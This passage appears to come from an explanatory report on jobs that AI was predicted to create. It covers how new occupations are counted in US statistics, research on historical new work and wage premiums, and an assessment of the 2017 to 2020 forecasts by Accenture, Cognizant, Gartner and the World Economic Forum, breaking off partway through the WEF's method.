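# Predicted AI-created occupations: what became of them and what that means for transition planning

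## How a new occupation is defined and counted

Since 2017, consultancies, employers and governments have published lists of jobs they expected artificial intelligence to create. The lists include AI trainers, who write, rate or correct the material a model learns from; data annotators, who label or sort images, text and sound for models to learn from; prompt engineers, who write and test instructions for AI models; and people who supervise automated systems and correct their mistakes. Such predictions inform transition planning, the decisions about training, income support and job matching that governments, employers and workers make ahead of expected job losses. Planners usually have to make these decisions before anyone knows which of the new jobs will last.

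Forecasts of job losses are also uncertain. In 2017 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projected that the United States and Europe would lose more than 4 million truck-driving jobs by 2030, assuming companies would deploy driverless trucks quickly. *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*, a September 2026 analysis from the Brookings Institution, cites this as a forecast that has not come true so far.

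Checking whether a predicted job came to exist is hard because a title can appear in many advertisements while few people hold it, and people can do a kind of work for years before an official list includes it.

### Tasks, job titles and occupations

A task is a piece of work, such as drafting a letter or labelling an X-ray. A job title is the name an employer or worker gives to a bundle of tasks. An occupation is a category in official statistics. The US government sorts all paid work into 867 detailed occupations under its Standard Occupational Classification. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* defines a job as the set of activities one individual performs, and an occupation as a group of many jobs whose holders all perform certain defining tasks. A hospital may employ a "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse", but federal statistics count that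 person as a registered nurse. Most titles never become occupations. The Census Bureau's *Changes to the Alphabetical Index of Occupations* (2022) reports more than 32,000 job titles for 570 occupation codes.

"Prompt engineer" has gained official recognition as a job title without becoming a separate occupation. In August 2024 the US Labor Department added it to the list of occupations in which employers may run registered apprenticeships. Federal rules reserve that list for work that an industry clearly identifies and commonly recognises. But the bulletin announcing the decision, the Office of Apprenticeship's *New Apprenticeable Occupation* (2024), classifies the role under the existing code for computer programmers. Its description of the work is also unclear. It contrasts prompt engineers with engineers who write code, but lists basic programming first among the skills an apprentice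 must demonstrate.

Less than nine months later, Fore's (2025) *Fortune* article, *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, described the job title as already obsolete. By July 2026, a Vanderbilt University guide (Fields, 2026) described prompt engineering as a duty within other jobs, such as computer systems analyst and technical solutions architect, and as a skill that professionals in many fields might need. This is absorption, in which a separate job title disappears because its tasks have become an ordinary part of other jobs and employers no longer hire someone only to do them.

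### Automation and new tasks

Economists explain the effect of automation on employment with the task model. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with older models in which machines and workers substitute for one another smoothly, so labour's share of national income can hardly fall quickly. The task model divides production into tasks, and in some of these a machine can replace a person completely. Once the machine costs less, employers stop paying people for that task. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, which ran the American telephone monopoly, installed mechanical switching city by city, and local employment of telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade of the change.

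Labour's share of income has risen as well as fallen over time, and the variety of jobs grew in medicine, software, entertainment and personal care while farming, textiles and mining shed workers. Automation alone would mostly have lowered labour's share and crowded workers into an ever narrower range of activities. The difference comes from new work, meaning tasks that employers did not previously pay people to do as a distinct job. New work restores some of the demand for labour that automation removes, an effect that economists call reinstatement. In the task model, labour's share holds when new tasks keep pace with automation and falls when they do not, which is how the model would explain a drop of about six percentage points in the United States since the early 2000s.

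The model does not guarantee that new tasks will keep pace with automation. In the extreme case, machines take over tasks until labour's share of income approaches zero. Machines may also later take over the new tasks, a clear risk for people who produce training data for machines. The model balances totals across an economy, so it doesn't show what happens to individuals. Telephone operators who lost their jobs and people who found work in new trades were often different people in different places.

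Autor and colleagues argue that expertise earns extra pay only if it is both necessary to a product that people buy and scarce among workers. The skill behind a new job title may meet both conditions for a while, but the extra pay should shrink as more people learn the skill, and shrink faster if the skill is easy to learn.

### What each source records and leaves out

The Census Bureau asks people in its American Community Survey to write down their main occupation and most important duties. Clerks then find the matching code in the bureau's Alphabetical Index of Occupations. The bureau adds a title to the index after people have reported it many times, and American researchers define new work as these newly added titles, such as "artificial intelligence specialist" in the 2000 edition and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. The great strength of this source is that it starts from a representative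 sample of people with actual jobs. However, it records only the job in which a person worked the most hours, so a warehouse worker who labels data in the evenings is counted only as a warehouse worker.

The index also reflects the bureau's workload. It gained very few titles in 1990 and 2010, which Autor and colleagues attribute to administrative priorities rather than a lull in new work. The edition they used stops at 2018, five years before employers began to talk much about prompt engineers. The index also doesn't show how many people hold each title. Researchers long assumed that if 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation are new, 5 per cent of its workers do new work. This implies that a new title gains its full share of workers at once and never loses them. When Autor and colleagues read workers' own written answers, they found about 18 per cent of workers in titles introduced since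 1970, while the older method implied about a third.

A count can change even when no one changes jobs. For the 2020 survey year, the Census Bureau added data-science titles to its index. This grouped answers that clerks had previously spread across many codes, and the official estimate for "other mathematical science occupations" changed noticeably.

The Labor Department's O\*NET database describes occupations but does not count the people in them. Its classification has 1,016 occupations, 923 of which have detailed data on tasks, skills and working conditions. The classification dates from 2019 and included four new and emerging occupations, all related to cybersecurity. Ten years earlier, the programme had searched 17 industry clusters for new occupations and added 153. O\*NET updates its data more often than its classification. According to O\*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release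 had new data from workers and occupational experts for 208 occupations, and a February release used employers' advertisements to update the job titles listed under 635 occupations. A new title can therefore enter O\*NET as another name for an existing occupation. According to O\*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), the programme has no employment figures from which to draw a sample of workers for many emerging occupations, so it surveys experts instead.

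Dissatisfied with this pace, researchers have turned to job advertisements. In *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) criticize the official database for infrequent updates and small samples, and present tools they built to extract tasks, skills and wages from more than 155 million online advertisements. Advertisements appear quickly and use employers' own words. Lightcast, a company that sells such data, already has separate categories for "Generative AI Engineer" and "ML Engineer".

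A job posting measures an employer's search for workers, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none. Brookings cites the case of nuclear technicians. In August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that their employment would fall 8 per cent over a decade, while postings for them rose about 68 per cent in 2025. The bureau's next projection was for growth, which Brookings counts in favour of postings, but that growth was only 1 per cent over ten years. The postings were an early guide to the direction of the change but almost no guide to its size.

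Many new titles never become established occupations, which adds a further difficulty. Rawat (2026), in *Noise Is Signal*, used software to group 84,988 advertisements from late 2022 to autumn 2024 by the similarity of their text, then searched those that fitted no group for small clusters that might be emerging occupations. Of 412 such clusters, 87 later grew into stable groups. Some of the most promising clusters that did not grow came from a single employer's naming habits. For example, "AI Solutions Architect" looked like an emerging occupation in 2023, but nearly all the advertisements came from one large cloud company. Others were brief surges in gig work. Rawat also reports that prompt engineers, absent from O\*NET, formed a stable group by early 2025. That date deserves some caution because the advertisements end in autumn 2024. It also comes only months before Fore declared the title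 dead.

Online profiles and résumés come closer to counting people. Brookings used such data to estimate that the number of workers who maintain machines in pharmaceutical plants rose from roughly 26,000 in 2008 to 57,000 in 2025. Official codes do not clearly show this combination of skills. But people choose their own titles, some keep old ones, and many have no profile. Brookings' *Employment records* notes that LinkedIn's insights are aggregated and depend on which users keep complete profiles, a limit that also applies to the company's widely quoted totals for AI jobs.

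Headcounts from online work platforms need the most care, and they matter for data annotation because much of it runs through platforms. *How many online workers are there in the world?* (2021) estimates that these platforms had 163 million registered profiles, but only about 14 million people had ever obtained work through them, and 3.3 million had completed at least ten projects or earned at least $1,000. A platform could truthfully advertise the largest figure, although only about one registered person in fifty had done a meaningful amount of work. The Census question undercounts workers because it leaves out side jobs.

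### How long official lists take

A new entry in the Standard Occupational Classification has to describe work that differs from existing occupations, and the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Labor Statistics has to be able to measure it in its surveys. There is no fixed minimum size, so a small occupation concentrated in one industry may qualify when a larger one spread thinly across the economy does not. Fine distinctions between similar jobs are also hard to capture in household surveys, where people describe their work in a few words. Both problems make it harder to add roles such as the checker of AI output, who might work in a bank, a hospital or a publishing house. Until a role gains its own entry, statisticians count its workers in the nearest existing occupation or in an "All Other" category.

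Revisions are slow. The last one took more than five years, and the government published the result on 28 November 2017, according to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about Industry and Occupation*. In the May 2020 employment figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics still grouped data scientists with other mathematical workers in a category of 59,680 people. Its *Employment and wages for newly defined occupations, May 2021* (2022) presents the May 2021 data, the first to include estimates for occupations that the revision had created. Those estimates came more than nine years after the revision began.

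The next edition of the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) takes effect in 2028. The public could first propose changes between June and August 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* schedules the final structure for 2027 but gives no date yet for the notice containing the committee's recommendations. After that, the government intends to consider revisions every ten years, so an occupation left out of the 2028 edition would wait until about 2038.

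Other countries recognise new occupations faster. China's labour ministry added 11 professions to its national list in September 2026, among them operators of AI-driven robots, and China Daily's *China's latest job classification update highlights digital and green professions* (2026) puts the resulting total of digital occupations at 113. Early recognition lets vocational schools start training sooner, but a ministry may name a profession before it can know whether employers will keep hiring for it.

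### Growth from a small base

Percentage growth can mislead when an occupation is new and small. Suppose the number of "AI output reviewers" in a country rises from 200 to 800 in a year. That is growth of 300 per cent, and a newspaper can truthfully call it the fastest-growing job in the country. Over the same year, an occupation of 500,000 clerks shrinks by 2 per cent, losing 10,000 jobs while the reviewers gain 600. If employers add another 600 reviewers the following year, growth drops to 75 per cent and looks like a slump, although the number of new jobs has not changed.

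Official projections also show that a high growth rate can mean relatively few new jobs. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), utilities are the fastest-growing major sector of the US economy from 2025 to 2035, but their 9.8 per cent growth amounts to 58,800 jobs. Private healthcare and social assistance is projected to grow 9.5 per cent and add more than 2.2 million.

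### Five questions for every predicted role

Five questions make a prediction of new jobs something that evidence can confirm or refute.

1. Did the title appear outside the forecast? Advertisements from several unrelated employers are good evidence, and so are workers who use the title for themselves. One company's private vocabulary is not.

2. How many people held it? The answer has to be a number of people who did the work for pay. Where only postings, registrations or growth rates exist, the number remains unknown, however large those figures are.

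3. How long did demand last, and did it end through automation, absorption, relocation or cancellation? Automation means that a machine took over the tasks. Relocation means that the work moved to another place or a cheaper contractor, and cancellation that an employer or government dropped the project that needed it. Someone who learned to write prompts can still use the skill after absorption, whereas automation may leave it worthless.

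4. What were pay and security like? An hourly rate means little without the number of hours on offer, and a contractor whom a platform can drop overnight is in a different position from an employee with notice and benefits.

5. Could displaced workers, those whose jobs had disappeared or moved, get in? Autor and colleagues find that new work goes disproportionately to younger and more educated people, even within the same occupation and industry. The prompt engineer apprenticeship of 2024 asked for 2,000 hours of learning on the job, and suggested 144 hours of related teaching in subjects such as Python programming and machine learning, which is a long way from the experience of most telephone agents or clerks.

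## New kinds of work in the United States, 1940 to 2023

The case for expecting AI to create new occupations rests largely on history. For the United States, the central evidence is *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that roughly 60 per cent of employment in 2018 was in job titles added to the Census Bureau's index since 1940. Converting a count of titles into a number of workers required an assumption that now looks too generous.

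### Counting new titles

Autor and colleagues compared editions of the Census Bureau's index of occupations from 1930 to 2018, each with about 35,000 titles. When clerks repeatedly find written census answers that match no title in the index, managers decide whether the work is distinct and common enough to add. The bureau doesn't mark new titles, and it also rewords old ones and removes gendered ones such as "key boy". The researchers therefore used software to match titles across successive editions and checked the apparent additions by hand. They rejected "software applications developer", for example, because the index already had "software developer". To count as new, a title had to add a specialisation, a method or tool, or a professional requirement.

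Many of the titles counted as new describe narrower versions of old work, such as fingernail technician (added in 2000) and solar photovoltaic electrician (2018). Titles for entirely new activities are rarer and can take decades to enter the index. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census, but "airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950.

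Before about 1980, new titles clustered in factory and clerical jobs near the middle of the pay range. Since then, most have appeared in well-paid professions, with a second cluster in low-paid services. In 2018, 60 per cent of workers overall were in titles added since 1940, but the share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers.

### From titles to workers

Public census data do not show how many people hold each job title, so the 2024 paper used a method from Jeffrey Lin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2009), Lin assumed that workers are spread evenly across an occupation's titles, so that the share of titles that are new is also the share of workers in new work. He estimated that 8.5 per cent of workers in 1980 did work that officials had not catalogued in 1965, and that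 4.4 per cent of workers in 2000 did work that was not in the 1990 catalogue. Lin used different catalogues for the two years, so the drop is not evidence that new work was becoming less common.

Lin tested the assumption on an unusual 1971 survey in which officials had coded workers by detailed title as well as by broad occupation. The share of new titles in an occupation tracked the share of workers in them fairly well, and new titles held slightly more people than old ones, which suggested that the method might understate new work. The test was limited, however, because only 3,885 of 12,695 titles appeared in the survey. Most new titles had no workers in it or almost none, so a few titles must have held most of the people.

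Lin's method ignores the time workers take to move into a new title, and it cannot show where new work is or who does it. In their 2026 follow-up, Autor and colleagues dealt with all three problems by using what workers wrote on census forms. For 2011 to 2023 they used confidential survey answers, matched each one to the most similar title within the same occupation, and counted a worker as doing new work only if the match to a new title was close. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers had titles introduced since 1970, far below the one in three that Lin's method gave. Lin's method was least accurate in sales, farming and mining, and transport. It was nearly exact for technicians and too low for health services.

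The 60 per cent figure comes from the same method, so it is probably too high. If the method overstated the share since 1940 as much as it did the share since 1970, the true figure would be closer to a third. The error is likely to be smaller, because titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to attract workers. Either way, a large minority of Americans, and perhaps a majority, work in specialities that the 1940 index did not list.

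### Who gets new work and what it pays

People with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than high-school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county, a sizeable gap against an average of 18.3 per cent. Workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new titles, and those aged 55 to 64 the least. City dwellers are also more likely to hold them, which fits Lin's earlier finding that new work is concentrated in places with many graduates and varied industries.

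New work for people without four years of college has shifted toward lower-paid jobs. In the 1940s, production and clerical jobs made up more than 40 per cent of this new work. They now make up less than 25 per cent, and health and personal services have overtaken them.

Workers in new titles earn about 17 per cent more than other workers, mostly because of the kinds of occupation in which new titles appear. When Autor and colleagues compared similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium fell to 1.8 per cent. It was about 4 per cent for titles linked to a new technology and 1 per cent for the rest, such as conference planner. The premium also varies with the title's age, as the table shows. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for gaps this small.

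| When the title entered the index | All new titles | Technology-linked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980 to 2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970 to 1980 | −0.8 | about 0 | −1.3 |

Autor and colleagues interpret the smaller wage premium for older job titles as a sign that new skills become less scarce over time. However, all the wages date from 2011 to 2023, so the table compares titles of different ages rather than following each title over time. Recent titles might be better-paid kinds of work. Autor and colleagues reply that the same slope appears for technology-linked titles and for the others, and they see no reason why both groups would happen to contain better jobs in recent decades. They cannot tell whether the premium faded because more people learned the skills or because demand for those skills fell.

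Another possibility is that people who go into new work would have earned more anyway. To examine this, the researchers linked individuals between the 1940 and 1950 censuses. Those who had held a new title in 1940 earned about 1 per cent more in 1950 than similar people who had not, whether or not they were still in new work. Most had moved to long-established titles by 1950, but 19 per cent held a new title, compared with 7 per cent of people who had started the decade in older ones.

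### Patents, imports and wartime factories

Not every kind of technology leads to new job titles. For the 2024 paper, the researchers compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of each occupation's output and tasks. They classed a patent as augmentation if it resembled the output, meaning that it could improve or vary what the workers produce, and as automation if it resembled the tasks. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the output of personal-appearance workers, and a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matched the tasks of mail handlers.

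New job titles appeared where augmentation patents accumulated, but automation patents did not predict them. Over a decade, 10 per cent more exposure to augmentation raised an occupation's employment by about 0.36 per cent, while 10 per cent more exposure to automation cut it by about 0.42 per cent. These estimates are based on the effects of breakthrough patents from two decades earlier, because inventors might have gone where employment was already changing.

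Demand for an occupation's products also affects how quickly new titles appear in it. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new titles in the occupations it hit. Changes in the population's age structure sped up their appearance in services such as practical nursing and housekeeping, where patents do little to explain new titles.

Governments can supply that demand. During the Second World War, the federal government paid for large factories across the United States. In the 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues compared counties that received plants worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not, leaving out major manufacturing centres. Before the war, the share of workers in new titles was the same in both groups. By 1950 it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and the gap within manufacturing was about twice as large. The effect is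 modest, since about 7 per cent of all workers held new titles, but the equal starting point is good evidence that the factories caused it.

Some of the benefit reached existing residents. Workers who were in these counties in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely to hold a new title in 1950 than comparable workers elsewhere. Technology-linked titles made up 85 to 90 per cent of the factories' effect. MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* wrongly gives that range as the technology-driven share of all new work in the 1940s. Nationally, about 46 per cent of workers in new titles in 1950 were in technology-linked ones.

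### How long a technology takes to spread

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, started from technologies instead of job titles. They traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. They argue that graduates have an advantage in learning a technology while it is new and lose it as the technology becomes standard. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), 57 per cent of the jobs associated with a technology require a college degree when it first appears, and 34 per cent do eighty years later. A technology's presence in the labour market peaks 35 years after its introduction.

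The job advertisements date from 2011 to 2023, so the researchers could not follow one technology for eighty years and instead compared technologies of different ages. Like Autor and colleagues, they therefore have difficulty separating the effect of age from differences between generations of technology. Still, the two groups worked independently with different data and found a similar pattern, in which work on a new technology pays best while it is hardest to enter. A displaced clerk without a degree would find more openings when a technology is twenty years old than when it is two, but would earn a smaller premium.

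Hassan and colleagues also estimate that 25 to 30 new technologies appeared each year before 1970, nearly 250 in the late 1980s, and about 100 by the mid-2000s. This suggests that the supply of new work in the United States has not been steady.

### Does the past support the prediction?

The argument from history is that new jobs appeared after earlier technologies, so they will appear after AI. It needs four claims to reassure anyone who might lose a job.

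1. New kinds of work have kept appearing and have come to employ many people.
2. New technology brought them about.
3. They made up for the work that machines took over.
4. AI will affect work much as earlier technologies did.

It is well established that new work has appeared steadily, even if Lin's method exaggerated how much. Much less is known about how many new titles failed. The Census Bureau does not systematically remove dead titles from its index, because one may occasionally return, and according to the 2024 paper this makes the index unsuitable for measuring obsolescence. Titles that disappeared within a few years may never have entered it, since clerks had to encounter a title repeatedly before adding it. The index therefore mostly lists titles that lasted long enough to be noticed.

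This objection applies less to the 2026 method, because a title that nobody holds adds nothing to the 18.3 per cent. But the method does not give the odds that a title announced today will last. Evidence from digitised books is a little more helpful. After entering the index, new titles typically lose 20 to 50 per cent of their prominence in print over three to five decades, though this covers only titles that were successful enough to be indexed.

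Technology brought about much new work, but only about a third of the workers in new job titles between 2011 and 2023 were in technology-linked ones. New titles came from innovations that augmented workers, so a system that only automates existing tasks gives no reason to expect any. In practice, the same occupations tend to face both augmentation and automation, and much depends on which is stronger.

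By two accounts, new work made up for the losses mainly in the decades before about 1980. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) estimates the balance between displacement and reinstatement from data on American industries. Between 1947 and 1987 the two were equal in size, according to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, and total pay per person grew by 2.5 per cent a year. From 1987 to 2017 that growth fell to 1.33 per cent, with almost none after 2000. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slowdown in labour demand to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They infer new tasks from changes in industry data rather than observing them directly, but the patent evidence in the 2024 paper points the same way. Automation reduced employment more strongly after 1980 than before,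 while the gains from augmentation weakened. According to the paper, however, its measures are too new to settle whether automation has sped up.

Machines can shrink an occupation sharply within a decade, as AT&T's switching equipment did with local telephone operators, but a technology's presence in the labour market takes 35 years to peak. Counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that would be 2057. AI may well spread faster. In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, a January 2026 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, David Autor said that at least half of workers already use it in their jobs. But faster adoption speeds up both displacement and new work, so it does not necessarily close the gap between them.

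Even if new jobs appear just as old ones disappear, they might go to other people. In the same interview Autor imagined a million jobs lost and a million created, and pointed out that the people who take the new jobs are usually not the ones who lost the old ones. Most people do not move from one skilled occupation to a very different one in mid-career, because the training takes too long. Their children make the change instead, as when a translator's daughter chooses data science. Autor thinks displaced workers can generally find other jobs, but that those jobs are unlikely to pay as well. The wartime counties are a partial exception, since people already living there did move into new specialities. But the government was paying for new factories there at the time, so their position was very different from that of someone whose employer has just automated the office.

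The deepest disagreement is about whether people will get the new tasks at all. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, whose role in farming shrank and then vanished after tractors arrived. In 2020 Daniel Susskind described the extreme case of the task model, in which labour's share of income approaches zero. Autor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but argue that new work has so far required human expertise that was scarce because it was new, which is why labour kept its place as old tasks disappeared.

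That answer describes what happened when only people could learn most new tasks. The record cannot show what happens otherwise, because it consists of titles that people reported holding. It omits new tasks that went straight to machines, which the 2024 paper acknowledges it could not measure. If AI systems can learn a new task about as quickly as people, the scarcity that supported new work in the past may be brief or may never arise.

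Early wage data give some reason to doubt that AI will follow the usual pattern, in which a new technology first raises demand for graduates. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) quotes research that found the first sustained fall in relative demand for college-educated workers in a series going back to 1914. Since 2022, pay has grown more slowly in occupations more exposed to generative AI, and this accounts for roughly 28 per cent of the fall in the college wage premium between 2022 and 2026. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the fall. Part of it would also fit the model of Hassan and colleagues, in which the premium was due to decline from the 2010s because fewer new technologies had been appearing. It may also be that displacement has come first and new work will follow.

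In the January interview, Autor called the emergence of new work from AI "a very uncertain process". His research centre at MIT expects the outcome to depend on whether AI extends workers' expertise or makes it commonplace. He is more definite that future jobs are hard to predict. When the host of the podcast 3 Takeaways asked him whether people could have predicted the kinds of jobs that earlier technologies created, he replied, "No, not very well."

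## The first forecasts of AI-created jobs, 2017 to 2020

Between 2017 and 2020, four organisations published forecasts of the work AI would create, which can be used to check Autor's view that people are poor at predicting new jobs. Accenture and Cognizant, two consulting and IT services companies, described the kinds of job they expected. Gartner, which sells technology research to businesses, and the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos, predicted how many jobs AI would create and by when.

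### Accenture's trainers, explainers and sustainers

*The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2017) predicted three categories of jobs. Trainers would teach AI systems how to perform, explainers would make the systems' decisions understandable to other people, and sustainers would keep the systems working as intended. The article, by Paul Daugherty, H. James Wilson and Nicola Morini Bianzino of Accenture, drew on an Accenture study of more than 1,000 large companies that were already using or testing AI. It described the roles as entirely new, with skills and training that "have no precedents".

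"The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create" (2017) illustrated the work of trainers with a Yahoo algorithm that could detect sarcasm online with at least 80 per cent accuracy. The people who built it were engineers, an established occupation. The article also proposed the title "empathy trainer" for a person who would teach AI systems to show compassion. Its example was Koko, a New York start-up whose software helped digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa to answer people more sympathetically, but one start-up's product is weak evidence for a new job title.

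The predicted work has lasted better than the predicted job titles. AI trainers and data annotators working for AI developers now do recognisably what Accenture expected of its trainers. The other two categories are harder to trace. A compliance officer, data scientist or outside auditor can check that a system is fair and its decisions explainable, so this work could spread widely without anyone holding the title of explainer.

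The forecast included no headcount or deadline for any of the three categories. One reader complained about this in the comments, guessing that the categories might add up to a million jobs, while some 31 million in transport, retail and services would disappear within 15 years. Another asked whether AI systems would become their own trainers, a question that matters for the data-labelling jobs discussed in the next section.

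In *Revisiting the Jobs Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, a recorded interview in MIT Sloan Management Review, Daugherty and Wilson talked more about skills than job titles. They argued that reasoning, creativity, social intelligence and sensory perception were gaining value, that technical training was useful but not essential, and that people would learn the new work best through apprenticeships. They also wanted employers to take over more of the retraining burden from workers. This advice is more useful to a course designer than a job title such as "empathy trainer", but it doesn't indicate how many places the course should have.

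### Cognizant's 21 jobs and its index

Cognizant's research group, the Center for the Future of Work, invented specific jobs for a 2017 report. According to a passage quoted in the Learning Ecosystems blog post *21 jobs of the future*, the group "imagined hundreds of jobs" that might follow from trends such as ageing populations, migration and quantum physics, then chose 21 that it expected to emerge within ten years. The list was based on these broad trends, with little visible use of employers' hiring plans.

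The firm was inconsistent about how literally people should take its forecast. The version in Digitalisation World's *21 jobs of the future* describes the jobs as "not science fiction" but posts that personnel departments would have to fill by 2028. A year later, in Cognizant's *There is a Future in Human Work* (2018), the firm invited readers to "ponder" 21 more jobs that were both plausible and futuristic. The titles in circulation by then included "augmented reality journey builder" and "cyber calamity forecaster". Benjamin Pring, who ran the research group, pointed out in remarks that Cognizant (2018) reprinted from Axios, an American news site, that people were already doing many of the jobs of the future.

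In November 2018 Cognizant launched the Jobs of the Future Index as a way of testing its own forecasts. Cognizant's *AI in the Workplace* (2018) describes the index as a quarterly measure of demand for 50 occupations in the United States. Economists at ESI ThoughtLab, a research firm, designed it using job advertisements collected by Burning Glass, a labour-market data company. They kept only advertisements that asked for digital skills, about 5 per cent of those Burning Glass tracked. They then divided each quarter's count by the count for the third quarter of 2016, so an index of 1.65 means 65 per cent more advertisements than in that quarter.

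Forty-five of the 50 occupations were existing jobs, such as data scientist, registered nurse and chief information officer. The other five were "proxy" jobs, meant to stand in for occupations that might emerge later. An index built this way can measure growth in demand for digital skills, but it can hardly show whether new occupations are appearing.

In its first annual review, Cognizant (2020) reported that its index rose 12.8 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2019, while all job postings rose 9.3 per cent. It admitted that the growth of new jobs was "more anemic than we originally forecast". The index had followed the general job market so closely that Cognizant wondered whether its jobs of the future were less futuristic than it had thought.

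Even the lead of 3.5 percentage points may be overstated, because the digital-skills filter could create growth by itself. Physicians were the index's fastest-growing healthcare job, up 211 per cent. Over the same year, advertisements for physicians of all kinds fell by about 6.7 per cent, while the share asking for digital skills rose from 0.7 to 2.4 per cent. Physicians added only 1,516 postings, about 3 per cent of the index's growth that year, but the same filter applied to every occupation. Some of the remaining growth may also have come from employers adding a line about software to advertisements for familiar jobs.

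The proxy jobs could also mislead in another way. *Top 10 Jobs of the Future* (Brown, 2021), an article on the World Economic Forum's website by Robert Brown, a vice president at the research group, listed ten leading jobs for 2030. It reported that openings for cyber calamity forecasters had grown 28 per cent in the first quarter of 2021. A reader could easily conclude that employers were advertising for cyber calamity forecasters, but Cognizant's own review lists that job among the proxies. For "human-machine teaming manager", Brown cited a 50 per cent rise in openings for robotics technicians, whom he called a forerunner. Demand for technicians to install and maintain machines does not show that anyone will employ managers for teams of people and robots.

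Cognizant blamed the weak growth of new jobs on the strong economy, arguing that there is little pressure to create new kinds of work when people can easily find existing kinds. Then the pandemic weakened the economy, and the index fell 28.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *Jobs of the future aren't exempt from the pandemic recession* (2020). Axios' *Coronavirus pandemic postpones jobs of the future* (2020) reported that it fell again in the third quarter, while job postings overall rose. Brown now said that companies were trying to stay in business instead of investing in digital growth. Both explanations may be right, since firms could plausibly see no need to create new kinds of job in a boom and be unable to afford them in a crisis. But a forecast is hard to prove wrong if either a strong or a weak economy can excuse its failure.

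By the second quarter of 2021 the index stood at 1.78, or 467,324 postings, only about 8 per cent above its level nearly two years earlier. Axios' *Jobs of the future are catching up to jobs of the present* (2021) reported that postings of all kinds had grown 56.8 per cent in a year, to a record 12.2 million, while postings for the jobs of the future had grown 22.3 per cent. Cognizant had set out to test whether its chosen jobs were growing faster than others, and found that they were in the first year but not in the recovery.

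Cognizant had planned the index as a "multi-decade initiative". The latest release that is easy to find covers the second quarter of 2021, and it is unclear exactly when Cognizant ended the series or whether it did so formally. The ten-year forecast period for the original 21 jobs has not quite ended, so a few of the titles could still catch on.

### Gartner's turning point

In November 2017, Gartner (2017) predicted that AI would create a total of 768,000 jobs and eliminate 943,000 in 2018, a net loss of 175,000. It predicted that in 2020 AI would create 2.3 million jobs and eliminate 1.8 million, a net gain of 500,000. Gartner expected occupations that people learn on the job to be hurt most, and the new jobs to include highly skilled, management and even entry-level positions. The following month, Gartner's *By 2020, Artificial Intelligence Will Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates* (2017)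 extended the forecast to "two million net-new jobs in 2025".

The evidence is thin. Gartner had surveyed more than 3,000 chief information officers, and 25 per cent of their organisations had deployed AI or planned to do so soon. Gartner did not explain in either announcement how it derived job totals from these adoption figures, which countries it counted, or whether the two million was a gain for 2025 alone or a running total. It sold the detailed analysis to clients.

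Nobody can check the 2020 figures directly, because statistical offices count people in jobs but do not record whether AI created those jobs. A firm that hires a data scientist in the year it installs a chatbot might have hired one anyway. The pandemic also changed employment in 2020 by far more than the half-million jobs in question.

Gartner's later statements are a more practical test of its forecast. Gartner (2025) said that AI's effect on the number of jobs worldwide would be neutral through 2026, and predicted that by 2028 AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) repeated that gains would exceed losses from 2028. If the effect was neutral in the mid-2020s, the two million net new jobs forecast for 2025 did not arrive. Gartner has moved the turning point from 2020 to 2028, and both dates were about three years ahead when announced. The 2025 and 2026 announcements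 do not mention the earlier forecast.

Gartner also changed its view of who would benefit. In 2017 it included entry-level posts among the millions of positions that AI would create, but by 2026 it was warning that AI was automating traditional entry-level roles, leaving junior staff with fewer chances to build judgement. Its analyst Kaelyn Lowmaster still expected more gains than losses overall, but thought AI would "break down millions of careers" along the way. Gartner's new date may turn out to be right, but its record on the old date is a reason not to base a retraining programme on the new one.

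### How a survey of 313 companies became 133 million jobs

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* gave the largest numbers, estimating that 133 million roles might emerge by 2022 and 75 million might be displaced.

1. Between November 2017 and July 2018, executives at 313 companies with about 15 million employees completed an online questionnaire. Most were heads of personnel. They estimated which jobs in their company would grow, shrink or stay stable, and what share of the workforce each group would make up in 2022.

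2. The Forum's researchers added up the answers, which implied 1.74 million jobs gained and 0.98 million lost within these companies.

3. They took estimates of non-agricultural employment from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, and reduced them to the part employed by large businesses. For this they used figures on company size from the World Bank, the United States and the European Union, and assumed that the mix of large and small firms would not change before 2022.

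4. They applied the companies' expected gains and losses to that larger workforce.

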